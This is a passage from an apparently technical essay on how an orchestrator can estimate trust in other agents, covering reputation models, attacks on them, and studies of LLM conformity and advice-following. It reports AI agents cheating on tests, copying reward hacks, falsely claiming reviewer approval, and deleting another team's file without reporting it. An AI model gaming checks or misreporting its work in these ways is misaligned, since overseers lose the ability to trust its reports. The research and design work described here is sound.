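The weights given to a client's own experience and to witness reports can determine which provider it chooses. In an example from Nunes and colleagues, provider B scores 0.55 for timeliness in the client's own experience and 0.70 among witnesses, while provider E scores 0.20 and 1.00. If the client gives its own experience three quarters of the weight, B wins by 0.59 to 0.40. If it gives witnesses three quarters, E wins by 0.80 to 0.66. In FIRE, the user sets the weights. TRAVOS bases them on the amount of evidence, so witness reports automatically count for less as the client gains more evidence of its own.

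### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

An estimate of 0.5 can mean that an agent fails half the time or that nobody has tried it. Subjective logic keeps these cases apart by splitting an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* successes and *s* failures, they are

*r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2) and 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

In subjective logic, an agent with 8 successes in 10 gets an opinion of 0.67 belief, 0.17 disbelief and 0.17 uncertainty, and one with 80 in 100 gets 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Belief plus half the uncertainty equals the beta estimate, so up to this point subjective logic is the beta model in a different notation. Subjective logic merges two independent opinions by adding their underlying counts.

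Problems arise when the orchestrator relies on a witness's opinion of the coding agent. Let the orchestrator's opinion of the witness be (*b*, *d*, *u*) and the witness's opinion of the coding agent be (*b*′, *d*′, *u*′). The standard discounting operator gives the orchestrator a belief of *bb*′ and a disbelief of *bd*′, and assigns the rest to uncertainty.

*Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone, 2014) shows that this operator is inconsistent with the rule for adding evidence. In the paper's example, Bob tests whether chocolate has medicinal qualities on Monday and again on Tuesday, and reports both results to Alice. Her opinion of Bob is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), and his results are (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). If Alice discounts each result and then merges them, she gets (0.314, 0.341, 0.345). If Bob merges them first and she discounts the merged result,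 she gets (0.227, 0.324, 0.449). The evidence is the same, but the first method makes her more certain because it counts her evidence about Bob twice.

The operator also limits how much a witness can contribute. Suppose the orchestrator has had six good reports from a witness and no bad ones, so its belief in the witness is 0.75. If the witness then reports 1,000 successes for the coding agent, the orchestrator counts them as about six, and it would count 10,000 as practically the same. Škorić and colleagues replace the operator with one that multiplies the reported counts by a factor that depends on trust in the witness. With a factor of 0.75, the 1,000 successes become 750, and the order of merging no longer matters.

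Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues (2013), in *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment*, also criticise the standard operator. They argue that when a witness is certain of a claim, the listener's opinion of the claim should equal its opinion of the witness. If that opinion is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, the standard operator returns (0.6, 0, 0.4), which turns distrust of the witness into uncertainty about the claim. In their tests against known true values, one of their replacement operators had lower error than the standard one on both measures.

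The two repairs conflict. Cerutti and colleagues require that belief in a claim never exceed belief in the witness, which is 0.75 here, but the 750 successes left after scaling give a belief of 0.997. Scaling the counts is reasonable if the witness sends signed test logs that the orchestrator can sample. If the witness only states a number, it could have invented all 1,000 successes, so the limit is safer.

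### Trust that passes through a network

With many agents, the orchestrator also needs to know how far to trust the agents that report on others, and the agents that report on those reporters. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, presents a way to compute all of these trust values at once, designed to keep fake files out of file-sharing networks. An agent's trust value is the sum of the ratings other agents give it, each weighted by the rater's own trust value.

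Four agents, A, B, C and D, are supposed to rate one another from experience. Each subtracts its number of bad experiences with a partner from its number of good ones and replaces any negative result with zero. It then divides each result by the sum of its results for all partners, so that the ratings it gives add up to 1. A has had good results mostly from B and sometimes from C, so it gives B 0.8 and C 0.2. B has dealt only with A and gives it 1. C and D have done no work for each other, but each gives the other a rating of 1.

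Every agent starts with a trust score of 0.25 and, in each round, passes its trust on in proportion to its ratings. After one round, A has 0.25, B 0.20, C 0.30 and D 0.25. A sends a fifth of its trust to C in every round, but C and D pass trust only to each other. Eventually C and D hold 0.5 each, and A and B hold nothing.

Kamvar and colleagues prevent this with a small set of pre-trusted agents, such as those run by the network's designers. In each round, a fixed share *a* of all trust goes to this set, and only the rest follows the ratings:

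*t*ₙₑᵥᵥ = (1 − *a*)*C*ᵀ*t* + *ap*.

Here *t* lists every agent's trust, *C* is the table of ratings, and *p* divides the fixed share among the pre-trusted agents. If A is the only pre-trusted agent, the totals settle at the following values.

| Agent | No pre-trusted agent | A pre-trusted, *a* = 0.2 | A pre-trusted, *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| B | 0 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
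| D | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

C and D still gain from praising each other at *a* = 0.2. Their combined trust is 0.33, but it would have been 0.09 if they had given no ratings, because EigenTrust treats an agent that rates nobody as if it trusted the pre-trusted set. Raising *a* shrinks this gain but also makes the result depend more on the designers' choice of pre-trusted agents and less on experience. The pair would have ended with no trust if A had never rated C well, and with all of it if the designers had mistakenly pre-trusted C.

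In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, the EigenTrust algorithm sharply reduced bad downloads even when up to 70% of the peers formed a hostile group. To stop peers from inflating their own scores, several other peers compute each score and settle disagreements by majority vote.

EigenTrust cannot give the orchestrator the *p* it needs. Its scores are shares of a total, so they rank agents without showing whether the best one is any good, and an agent with a bad record can get the same zero as one that nobody has tried. EigenTrust also assumes that agents that do good work give honest ratings. Škorić and colleagues point out that this assumption often fails in practice. Subjective logic separates trust in an agent's work from trust in its ratings, so the orchestrator can rely on a coding agent's patches while ignoring its ratings of rivals.

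### Attacks and replies

False blame is harder to expose than false praise. Suppose a coding agent has succeeded on all ten jobs it did for the orchestrator, and a rival reports 40 failures. Taken at face value, the report cuts the estimate from 0.92 to 0.21, low enough that the orchestrator should rewrite every patch from scratch. If the rival had lied in the agent's favour, the next few patches would have revealed it. But after false blame the orchestrator stops using the agent's patches, so it never gets the evidence that would lower its trust in the rival's reports. TRAVOS gives some protection, because under it the orchestrator doesn't consult witnesses once it is confident in its own experience. EigenTrust sets negative totals to zero, so a false accuser can withhold its own trust from a victim without reducing the trust others gave. An orchestrator can also occasionally give a blamed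 agent a small job and check the result, to find out whether the accusers were right.

One operator can also create many fake identities and have them all vouch for its agent. Any method that adds up reports from strangers fails against this attack, because a hundred invented witnesses count a hundred times as much as one. The remedy is to give a witness no weight until its opinions have proved accurate. EigenTrust's pre-trusted set has a similar effect. In the example with A pre-trusted, replacing D with fifty fake agents would leave the hostile group's total at 0.33, since the group can only recirculate the trust that A sends to C. Without a pre-trusted set, each extra identity would add its own starting share of trust.

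An agent with a bad record can leave and return under a new name. An agent with 2 successes and 6 failures has an estimate of 0.3, but as a newcomer it gets 0.5. Kamvar and colleagues therefore require that newcomers gain no advantage. The shop could start every new agent as if it had already failed three times, which gives an estimate of 0.2. Honest newcomers would then need 60 straight successes instead of 15 before the orchestrator merged their patches unread. They might never get to build that record, because at 0.2 the orchestrator does better to rewrite a patch than to check it. Tying the record to something expensive to replace, such as a registered company, avoids much of this burden on honest newcomers but gives up the anonymity that Kamvar and colleagues wanted to preserve.

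An agent can also behave well on small jobs to win a large one and then cheat on it. Thirty flawless patches to help pages give an estimate of 0.97, which is enough to merge an ordinary patch unread. The thresholds offer some defence because they rise with the possible loss. If a bad payment patch would cost the shop 1,000 dollars instead of 10, the coding agent would need almost 2,000 straight successes before its work could skip a check that costs 0.5 dollars. But a software agent might complete 2,000 trivial jobs in a day. Forgetting old results does not help, because the harm comes before the first failure enters the record. The beta model assumes that an agent has one success rate whatever it stands to gain, and Wang, Hang and Singh state the same assumption for their own method. The orchestrator should therefore keep separate records for jobs with different stakes and check the large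 ones however good the record on small ones is.

### What a record belongs to

A human contractor's record stays with one person, but an AI agent's operator can copy the agent or quickly change its model, prompt, tools or memory.

If ten copies of a coding agent with the same model and prompt have each written ten patches, it makes sense to pool the hundred results as evidence about the agent. Pooling also stops an operator from escaping a bad record by shutting down one copy and starting another. But if all ten copies fail on the same tax rule, the beta model will count ten independent failures, even though they reveal only one weakness.

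A new prompt can change an agent's behaviour a great deal. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited each of the 1,518 runs. Cheating included looking up published solutions and reading the answer from the test system's files. The models cheated 33.0% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure. However, four models cheated more when instructed not to. An orchestrator therefore can't assume that an agent will be at least as reliable under a stricter prompt as its record suggests.

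An agent's behaviour depends on what it has seen, even when its model and prompt are fixed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, based on six frontier models, that could cheat to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat copied it. The effect carried over to a new problem with no shared submissions to look at, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. Two copies of an agent with different memories can therefore deserve different reliability estimates, and a clean record from solo work is poor evidence of how the same agent will behave in a team.

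Vaid also found that most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". A reputation system that publishes the offending patch along with the bad rating could therefore spread the cheat. Publishing only the rating would avoid this.

When an agent's prompt or model changes, the orchestrator can keep the old record but give it less weight. If it counts each of 100 old results as a tenth of a new one, 80 successes in 100 become 8 in 10. The estimate falls only from 0.79 to 0.75, but it responds much faster to new results. The right weight depends on how large the change is, and may be zero for a new model from another developer.

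### Starting from published tests

When an agent has no relevant record, published tests can help others estimate its reliability. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety tests. One of them measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

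Models from the same company differ widely in how often they cheat. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice as often as Neon, and Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%, compared with 4.1% for Opus 5.5. Knowing which company made a model is therefore a poor substitute for testing it. Small differences between models are weaker evidence. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to Astra's or to Neon's.

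The orchestrator can start the beta model from such a figure instead of from one imagined success and one imagined failure. Because the test differs from the shop's work, it might count the whole test as only ten results. Astra's estimated honesty then starts at 0.992 and Gemini 3.8 Flash's at 0.372. After each does 20 jobs that prove honest on inspection, the estimates are 0.997 and 0.79, so the published test still makes a large difference. These estimates cover only honesty, and the orchestrator needs a separate one for competence.

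Published cheating rates also depend on how thoroughly testers look for cheating. An earlier audit of cybersecurity runs found it in 3.4% of successful runs, compared with 37.1% of successes under the ordinary prompt in Kouremetis's data. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, describes the cheating rates in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

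Data from real work may give a better starting estimate of an agent's reliability than any test. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. That figure mixes many models and tasks, so it is suitable for an agent the orchestrator knows almost nothing about. In some sessions, the coding agent falsely claimed that a review agent had approved its work. An orchestrator that builds its record from reviews should therefore get each verdict directly from the reviewer.

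## How language-model agents actually treat what other agents tell them

Language models do not apply the formulas above unless someone makes them do so. In experiments, they usually start by believing other agents, and they often give up a correct answer when several others disagree. Stronger models learn from a partner's record, at least when they can find out whether the partner was right.

### A scout that lies

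Anthropic tested whether a model can catch a liar without being warned that a source might be unreliable. A listening agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not observe, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted scouts reported on overlapping parts of that world, such as the speed of a route, and one of them lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered. The listener could work out that a scout was unreliable because a false report would eventually contradict an honest one.

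Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies. The first averages all the reports, even when they contradict each other. The second excludes the liar as soon as its reports have contradicted those of two other scouts. On the routing task, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62% as the liar lied more often, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models closed more of the gap between the first policy's performance and the second's, and the models ranked in the same order in all four scenarios.

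Each round of this test had one liar and three honest scouts, so a listener could do well by distrusting whichever scout disagreed with the rest. If two scouts had told the same lie, a listener following that rule might have distrusted an honest one. A good score therefore shows that a model notices contradictions and acts on them, but not that it can tell who is honest.

### A fact that only one agent holds

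In Anthropic's hidden-profile test, which comes from social psychology, groups of four agents discussed and then voted on two options in scenarios about hiring, investment or buying property. The facts that all four shared favoured the worse option, but facts held by individual agents showed that the other was better, so an agent arguing from those facts was right even if it was alone. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so 17–36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

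A group can fail this test because the agent with the decisive fact keeps quiet, or because the others hear the fact and give it too little weight. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) separated these causes with 65 tasks. In one task, four agents must choose where to send people in an emergency: a city across a bridge, a town beyond a tunnel, or a hill. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to the hill. Each also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, or a fire is blocking the truck. Each fact looks harmless by itself, but the first two together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel.

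Across 15 models, groups in which each agent had only some of the facts got 30.1% of tasks right, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Li and colleagues then changed the software so that every agent's first message contained everything it knew. On 18 of the tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents readily used one another's facts once they had them, so the groups had failed mainly because agents didn't share what they knew, not because they distrusted one another.

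Asking agents to share information helped much less than requiring them to. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups reached 46.7% when prompted to share all their information, and 36.7% when told only that others might know different things. A fixed procedure raised GPT-4.1 to 80.0% on the 18 tasks. Each agent had to state one or two relevant facts and one reason the leading option might be wrong, and later sum up the strongest evidence before voting. As with the required departure airport field in the travel example, others would notice if an agent left an answer blank.

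These models are from 2025, and Mythos 5's score suggests that the weakness shrinks as models become more capable. People have the same weakness. On the three tasks that Li and colleagues also gave to human groups, 38.5% of people chose correctly after discussion, compared with 60.4% of people who had all the facts from the start.

### Why more suspicion is no remedy

Instructing an agent to discount any report that no other agent supports helps in the scout test, because the unsupported reports come from the liar. It makes matters worse in the hidden-profile test, because no other agent can support the report about the dam. An instruction to be more trusting would have the opposite effects. Anthropic concludes that adjusting an agent's general level of trust can only replace one failure with the other.

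An agent could do better by distinguishing reports that others contradict from reports that others simply don't confirm. Other scouts who have seen the same route contradict the liar's report about it, but nobody denies that the dam is about to open, because the other agents know nothing about the dam. Lack of support is weak evidence against a report when no one else was in a position to support it. But this rule gives no protection against an invented fact that no other agent can check. The agent then has to rely on the source's record or do its own check.

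Telling one of the four agents to argue against the others had similarly mixed results. In tests by Li and colleagues, the scores of GPT-4.1 groups on three tasks rose from 23.3% to 49.2%. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups, which had been sharing their facts well on those tasks, fell from 88.9% to 30.6%.

### Giving way to a majority

Conformity means switching to the answer others give because they give it, without new evidence. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measured it in 23 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered a question alone, then again after reading that its peers, whose answers were scripted, all gave a different one. The table shows the results when four peers were all wrong and when they were all right.

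| Questions | Wrong peers: right answers that switched to theirs | Right peers: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad multiple-choice exam) | 22.8% | 59.6% |
| GPQA (hard science) | 54.8% | 70.0% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 71.0% | 94.3% |

One peer giving a wrong answer led models to abandon 11.2% of their right answers on MMLU. Some of these had been lucky guesses, which there is little reason to keep. When a model had kept its right answer against one wrong peer, four wrong peers still changed it 14.7% of the time on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. More knowledgeable models abandoned right answers less often, but model size made no difference. On MMLU, peers who claimed to be certain persuaded less often (18.6%) than peers who just stated the answer, and peers who gave a one-line reason persuaded slightly more often (24.9%).

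How often an agent conforms to its peers doesn't by itself show whether it weighs their answers badly, because conforming is sometimes right. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of its answer to a question with four options, and four peers all choose the same other option. If each peer is right 70% of the time and the peers err independently, with errors spread evenly over the wrong options, the odds are about 90 to 1 in favour of their answer, and the agent should switch. If the peers are copies of one model that always err together, they count as a single peer, and the odds are about 4 to 1 in favour of the agent's own answer.

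Hussain and Nielbo therefore measured how each remedy affected both right answers and corrections. They tried five instructions meant to make models firmer, and each one that clearly protected right answers also blocked corrections. The strongest, called Reflection, saved another 7.9% of right answers on MMLU but lost 15.3% of the corrections. It helps overall only where unanimous peers would mislead an agent that was right almost twice as often as they would correct one that was wrong. One instruction, written to avoid this tradeoff, told the model to decide on the merits and to change its answer only for a reason it could name. It saved 4.9 points of right answers and lost 10.7 points of corrections.

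Reasoning step by step before answering was the only remedy that improved both scores, and it did so only in the MMLU subjects where reasoning can produce the answer, such as mathematics and physics. In those subjects, models kept 77.9% of their right answers, up from 70.7%, and accepted 72.5% of corrections, up from 62.9%. Neither figure changed much in subjects that depend on recall. Reasoning helps when it gives the agent its own evidence to weigh against what its peers say. In the shop, the orchestrator would get such evidence by running the tests itself before reading the reviewing agent's verdict.

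In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested four open-weight models on seven sets of questions and found that peer agreement misled right models much more easily than it corrected wrong ones. Hussain and Nielbo found that correction was easier on all three of their question sets. The two studies used different models, questions and prompts, so a developer would have to measure which effect is stronger in their own system. Qu and colleagues also found that models moved towards a peer's answer when the peer was labelled as an authority, whether or not the answer was right.

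A label that carries no information about competence can still change how often a model conforms to its peers. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, had 12 open-weight models face seven peers who agreed on a wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label, 16.7% when a label placed the peers in the model's own group, and 7.6% when it placed them in another. The groups were AI and human, different model families, or Blue and Green. Telling a Blue model that its peers were Green cut conformity to 4.2%.

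Soffer and colleagues also added one peer who gave the right answer. This ally made no clear difference when it belonged to the same group as the majority. When the majority shared the model's group and the ally did not, conformity rose to 21.4%, so a correct objection from an outsider made the model more likely to give the wrong answer. Step-by-step reasoning roughly halved conformity towards unlabelled peers, to 6.7%, and removed most of the effect of the labels. When agents don't reason step by step, an attacker who controls how they introduce themselves can shift a group's answers without offering any argument.

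### Following advice that the model itself rates as bad

Peers in conformity tests usually just state an answer. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models with an advisor that argued its case. The models had to find a safe download among websites carrying viruses, pick the best marketplace listing while avoiding a scam, or choose the one code change out of four that safely fixed a vulnerability. The advisor, GPT-5, had the correct answer. Its instructions were to help in some runs and to mislead in others.

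Working alone, the models succeeded 67–74% of the time on average. Misleading advice lowered their success rate by 40.6 points, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. Misleading advice did the least harm on code tasks, at 25.8 points, and the most on website tasks, at 50. There were only 24 tasks, so the figures for any one model are rough. But a high score when working alone did not predict resistance to bad advice.

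When asked, the models could tell helpful advice from misleading advice. Robinson and colleagues had them rate the advised action from −1 (defeats the purpose of the task) to +1 (the best possible action). Misleading advice averaged −0.47 and helpful advice +0.54. The models therefore failed in acting on their judgments of the advice. Chu and Huang similarly found that several models responded to evidence about a partner but chose the wrong action.

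One remedy was a warning in the prompt that the advice might be manipulative. The other was a program that keeps the advice away from the agent's own reasoning. In separate conversations, the model extracts the action the advisor wants, rates that action without seeing the arguments for it, and chooses its own action. The program gives the advisor a trust score, starting at 0.5, and takes the advised action over the model's own only if that score is higher than the model's usual success rate.

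| | With misleading advice | With helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | +18.1 points | −15.6 points |
| Separate rating and trust score | +36.4 points | −17.2 points |

The program's settings explain much of why it rejects good advice. After one piece of advice with a positive rating *v*, the trust score rises to 0.5 + *v*²/4. A rating of 0.54 raises it only to 0.57, so a model that normally succeeds 70% of the time would keep its own choice, and would switch only for advice rated above about 0.89. Given these results, the program is worthwhile if more than about 32% of advice is misleading, and the warning is worthwhile if more than about 46% is. Basing the starting score on the advisor's record, instead of using 0.5 for everyone, should reduce the amount of good advice rejected.

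### How a partner's record changes checking

In all these tests, the agent has little or no history with its peers. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) used an escape-room game to study how models treat a partner they have worked with before. Four agents each hold one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes when one of them submits the correct four-part password. For the other three puzzles, an agent sees who has endorsed an answer but not the answer itself.

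In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see a puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random. Three of the four agents run on the model under test. The fourth, D, follows a script, and Chen chooses the games in which its answer is wrong. The others never see D's answer, but they can infer an error when someone who paid to check D's puzzle gets a different result, or when a volunteer dies.

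Paying to check D's puzzle shows doubt about D, but some models check everyone often, so Chen compared each model with a version that forgot each game when it ended. If the version with memory checks less, the difference is due to what it has learned about its partners. The table gives the average number of checks per game and the share aimed at D.

| Model | Checks, no memory | Checks, D always right | Checks, D wrong in first game only | Share aimed at D, no memory | Share aimed at D, wrong in first game only |
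|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% | 22% |

When D was always right, the four more capable models checked 60–85% less. GPT-5.4-mini, which checked little to begin with, checked about 40% less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed.

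After D failed once early on, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed a much larger share of their checks at D. Opus and Sonnet did not, and Chen describes them as re-checking the whole team. The contrast is less sharp if we compare these games with those in which D was always right. Multiplying checks by shares, we find that Gemini 3.1 Pro made about 0.8 more checks of D per game but 1.4 more of its other teammates, so most of its extra checks were of agents that had done nothing wrong. Sonnet's checking barely differed between the two conditions, which looks more like ignoring one early failure than blaming the whole team. When D instead failed twice after three good games, Sonnet's checks rose from 2.2 to 2.9 and Opus's from 1.3 to 2.5.

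Trust took longer to return after a failure than to form initially. Chen likens this to the human tendency to give bad impressions more weight than good ones, but an agent that only counted results would also recover slowly. Under the beta estimate, a partner that succeeds at its first three jobs has an estimated reliability of 0.8, while one that fails its first job needs seven successes afterward to reach the same estimate.

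The effect of timing is harder to reconcile with the models counting failures. When D failed in the first two games, Sonnet later aimed 57% of its checks at D, compared with 24% when D failed in the first and fifth games. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. Letting old results fade would not explain this either, because it would make an agent more suspicious after the more recent failure. The figures for spread-out failures include games 2 to 4, when D had failed only once, but a rough correction for this closes less than two fifths of Opus's gap and none of Sonnet's. The total number of checks was almost the same in both cases, so clustering changed how the models divided their checks among agents.

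Chen suggests that the models' memory is the cause. Each agent carries a written summary from game to game, and two failures in a row are easier to summarize as a sign of an unreliable partner than scattered failures are. If so, an orchestrator that stored a table of results instead of a summary might judge its partners more evenly.

Excessive checking did more harm in this game than misplaced trust. In the games where D sometimes failed, GPT-5.1 agents survived 84.4% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents 43.8%. Caution protected the Flash agents from wrong passwords, which killed them in less than 1% of cases, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.1. But they died at random in about 56% of cases because nobody had volunteered, compared with about 11% for GPT-5.1. The rules make hesitation deadly, so the size of this effect is a poor guide to ordinary work, where a late patch may harm the shop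 far less than a bad one. No single policy between these extremes was best, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost as well as GPT-5.1 when D was always right but fell behind Sonnet when D failed repeatedly.

The study used only 5 to 10 runs per condition, simple arithmetic and a scripted partner. Newer models have since replaced most of those it tested. Its method would work in other settings, because it requires only a check with a price, a partner whose record the experimenter controls, and a version of the agent without memory.

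### Judging the peer before reading its answer

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, found models that made almost no use of a peer's track record. They trained two small models, each with about three billion parameters, to answer mathematics and coding questions with two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. The prompt included five earlier rounds in which both peers had answered.

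Two tests then showed what the models had learned. In one, the peers swapped roles, so that the peer with the perfect record was now wrong. A model that relied on the record should follow it and fail. In the other, both peers were wrong. These are the results for Qwen 2.5-3B on mathematics:

| Peers in the test | Model sees peers' answers only | Model also sees their reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Same roles as before | 73.0% | 86.5% |
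| Roles swapped | 62.2% | 81.1% |
| Both wrong | 5.4% | 48.7% |

Swapping the roles did little damage, so the model was mostly judging the current answers rather than the peers. That is reasonable when it can recognise a right answer, but the test with two wrong peers shows that it often could not. When shown two wrong answers without any reasoning, it solved 5.4% of the problems, compared with 64.9% for the same model trained to work alone. The training probably encouraged this, because one of the two peers had always been right, so picking one of their answers had always been a sound policy.

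The remedy, Epistemic Context Learning, splits the work into two steps. In the first, the model sees only the history, from which it writes a short profile of its peers and, in one version, names the most trustworthy. In the second, it sees the profile, the new question and the peers' new answers, but no longer the history. Separating the steps stops a persuasive new answer from influencing how the model judges the peer who gave it. Training also rewards the model for naming the right peer. With both changes, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 86.5% to 100% when it could see the peers' reasoning. When it could see only their answers, adding the reward without separating the steps lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 62.2%, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers.

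The larger models needed no training to benefit. In a harder test, one of four peers was always right and the other three defended answers with planted errors. Seeing only the peers' answers, Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.4% without the history and 97.8% with the two-step method on 90 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. GPT-5-mini went from 84.4% to 87.8%, a gain of only three questions. On 40 GPQA questions, Gemini 3 Pro went from 90% to 100%. The method also helped in most cases when the peers were ordinary models of different strengths. On GPQA, again with answers only, DeepSeek V3.2 went from 77.5% to 85.0% and GPT-5-mini from 85.0% to 92.5%. But Gemini 3 Flash fell from 92.5% to 85.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 90.0% to 85.0%, probably because the best peer in that test was Gemini 3 Flash itself, which left them little to gain.

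An agent that has learned to use a record can also lose accuracy when the record is misleading. When the trusted peer turned wrong, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 97.8% to 66.7%, below the 84.4% it scored without any history. On these figures, the method improves accuracy overall as long as the trusted peer turns wrong in fewer than about 43% of cases. With the version that writes a free-form summary and names no peer, accuracy fell from 96.7% to 46.7%, and the limit drops to about 25%. Few honest peers would change that much, but an agent that builds up a good record in order to cheat later could choose when to do so. GPT-5-mini lost less, falling from 87.8% to 78.9%, apparently because it still checked the trusted peer's answer.

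### When models use a partner's history

Chen's models relied on their partner's record, while those in the swap test hardly used it. One likely reason is model size. Zhou and colleagues ran the swap test without their remedy only on three-billion-parameter models, and the two smaller models in Chen's study also adjusted less to a reliable partner. Larger models can interpret a record. When asked to name the most reliable of four peers, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash were right 85–100% of the time. Nobody has tested what they would do with the history without first being asked to judge it.

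The tasks also differ in what other evidence the agent has. In the escape room, the agent can't see a partner's answer, so the partner's record is almost the only evidence about an unchecked puzzle. In the question-answering task, the agent sees its peers' new answers, sometimes with a page of confident reasoning, and these draw some of its attention away from the record.

Feedback was also clearer in the escape room than in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. A successful escape confirms that every part of the password was right, and an agent can settle an arithmetic puzzle by paying for a check. The history that Zhou and colleagues supplied lists old questions and each peer's answers but does not mark which answers were right, so a model has to solve the questions itself to grade its peers. The trained Qwen 3-4B and 8B models could do this on MMLU-Pro, where they identified the reliable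 peer 82–99% of the time. On GPQA, which was often too hard for them, they did so 40–53% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Neither study varied model size, visibility and feedback separately, so we can't tell which matters most. An orchestrator's designers can still act on visibility and feedback by marking every past result as right or wrong and having the orchestrator read a partner's record before it sees the partner's new work.

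### What trust games miss

Many studies of trust between models use games from economics. In an investment game, one player decides how much money to hand to a partner, who receives a multiple of it and may return some. Experimenters treat the amount handed over as a measure of trust. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2026) compared this measure with two others in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3. One was a psychological questionnaire about the partner, and the other was how often the partner could persuade the model to change its usual answer to a contentious question.

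Before each measurement, the researchers tried to build trust, for example with three rounds of small talk or a system prompt describing a long collaboration. All these methods made the models easier to persuade, even though the persuasive message stayed the same. Small talk combined with a trusting system prompt raised the share of changed answers on yes-or-no questions by 17–25 percentage points. In the investment games, models invested less as the stakes rose from 10 to 100,000 dollars. Small talk made DeepSeek-V3 invest less in high-stakes games, although it also made the model much easier to persuade. A developer who had run only the games would have concluded that small talk made the model more cautious.

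Across 24 ways of building trust, the correlation between investing more in the games and being easier to persuade ranged from −0.04 to −0.26. With so few cases, correlations of that size are hard to tell from zero, so the games did not predict persuasion in either direction. The questionnaire did not predict it any better. Buyl and colleagues conclude that self-reports and classical trust games "can hide deeper vulnerabilities". The models are now old, and changing one's mind on a contentious question is not always an error. But the same caution applies to the escape room, which measures how often an agent checks a partner but doesn't test whether a friendly partner could talk it out of checking. The developer would have to send the shop's orchestrator a broken patch with a pleasant message to find out whether the coding agent's pleasantness would get the patch merged.

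## Combining answers from several agents

Instead of relying on one agent, an orchestrator can put the same question to several and combine their answers. The simplest way is a majority vote. Suppose five agents judge whether a patch is safe, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of the agents are, which has a probability of

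10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ = 0.837.

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if every voter is more likely to be right than wrong and the voters err independently, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

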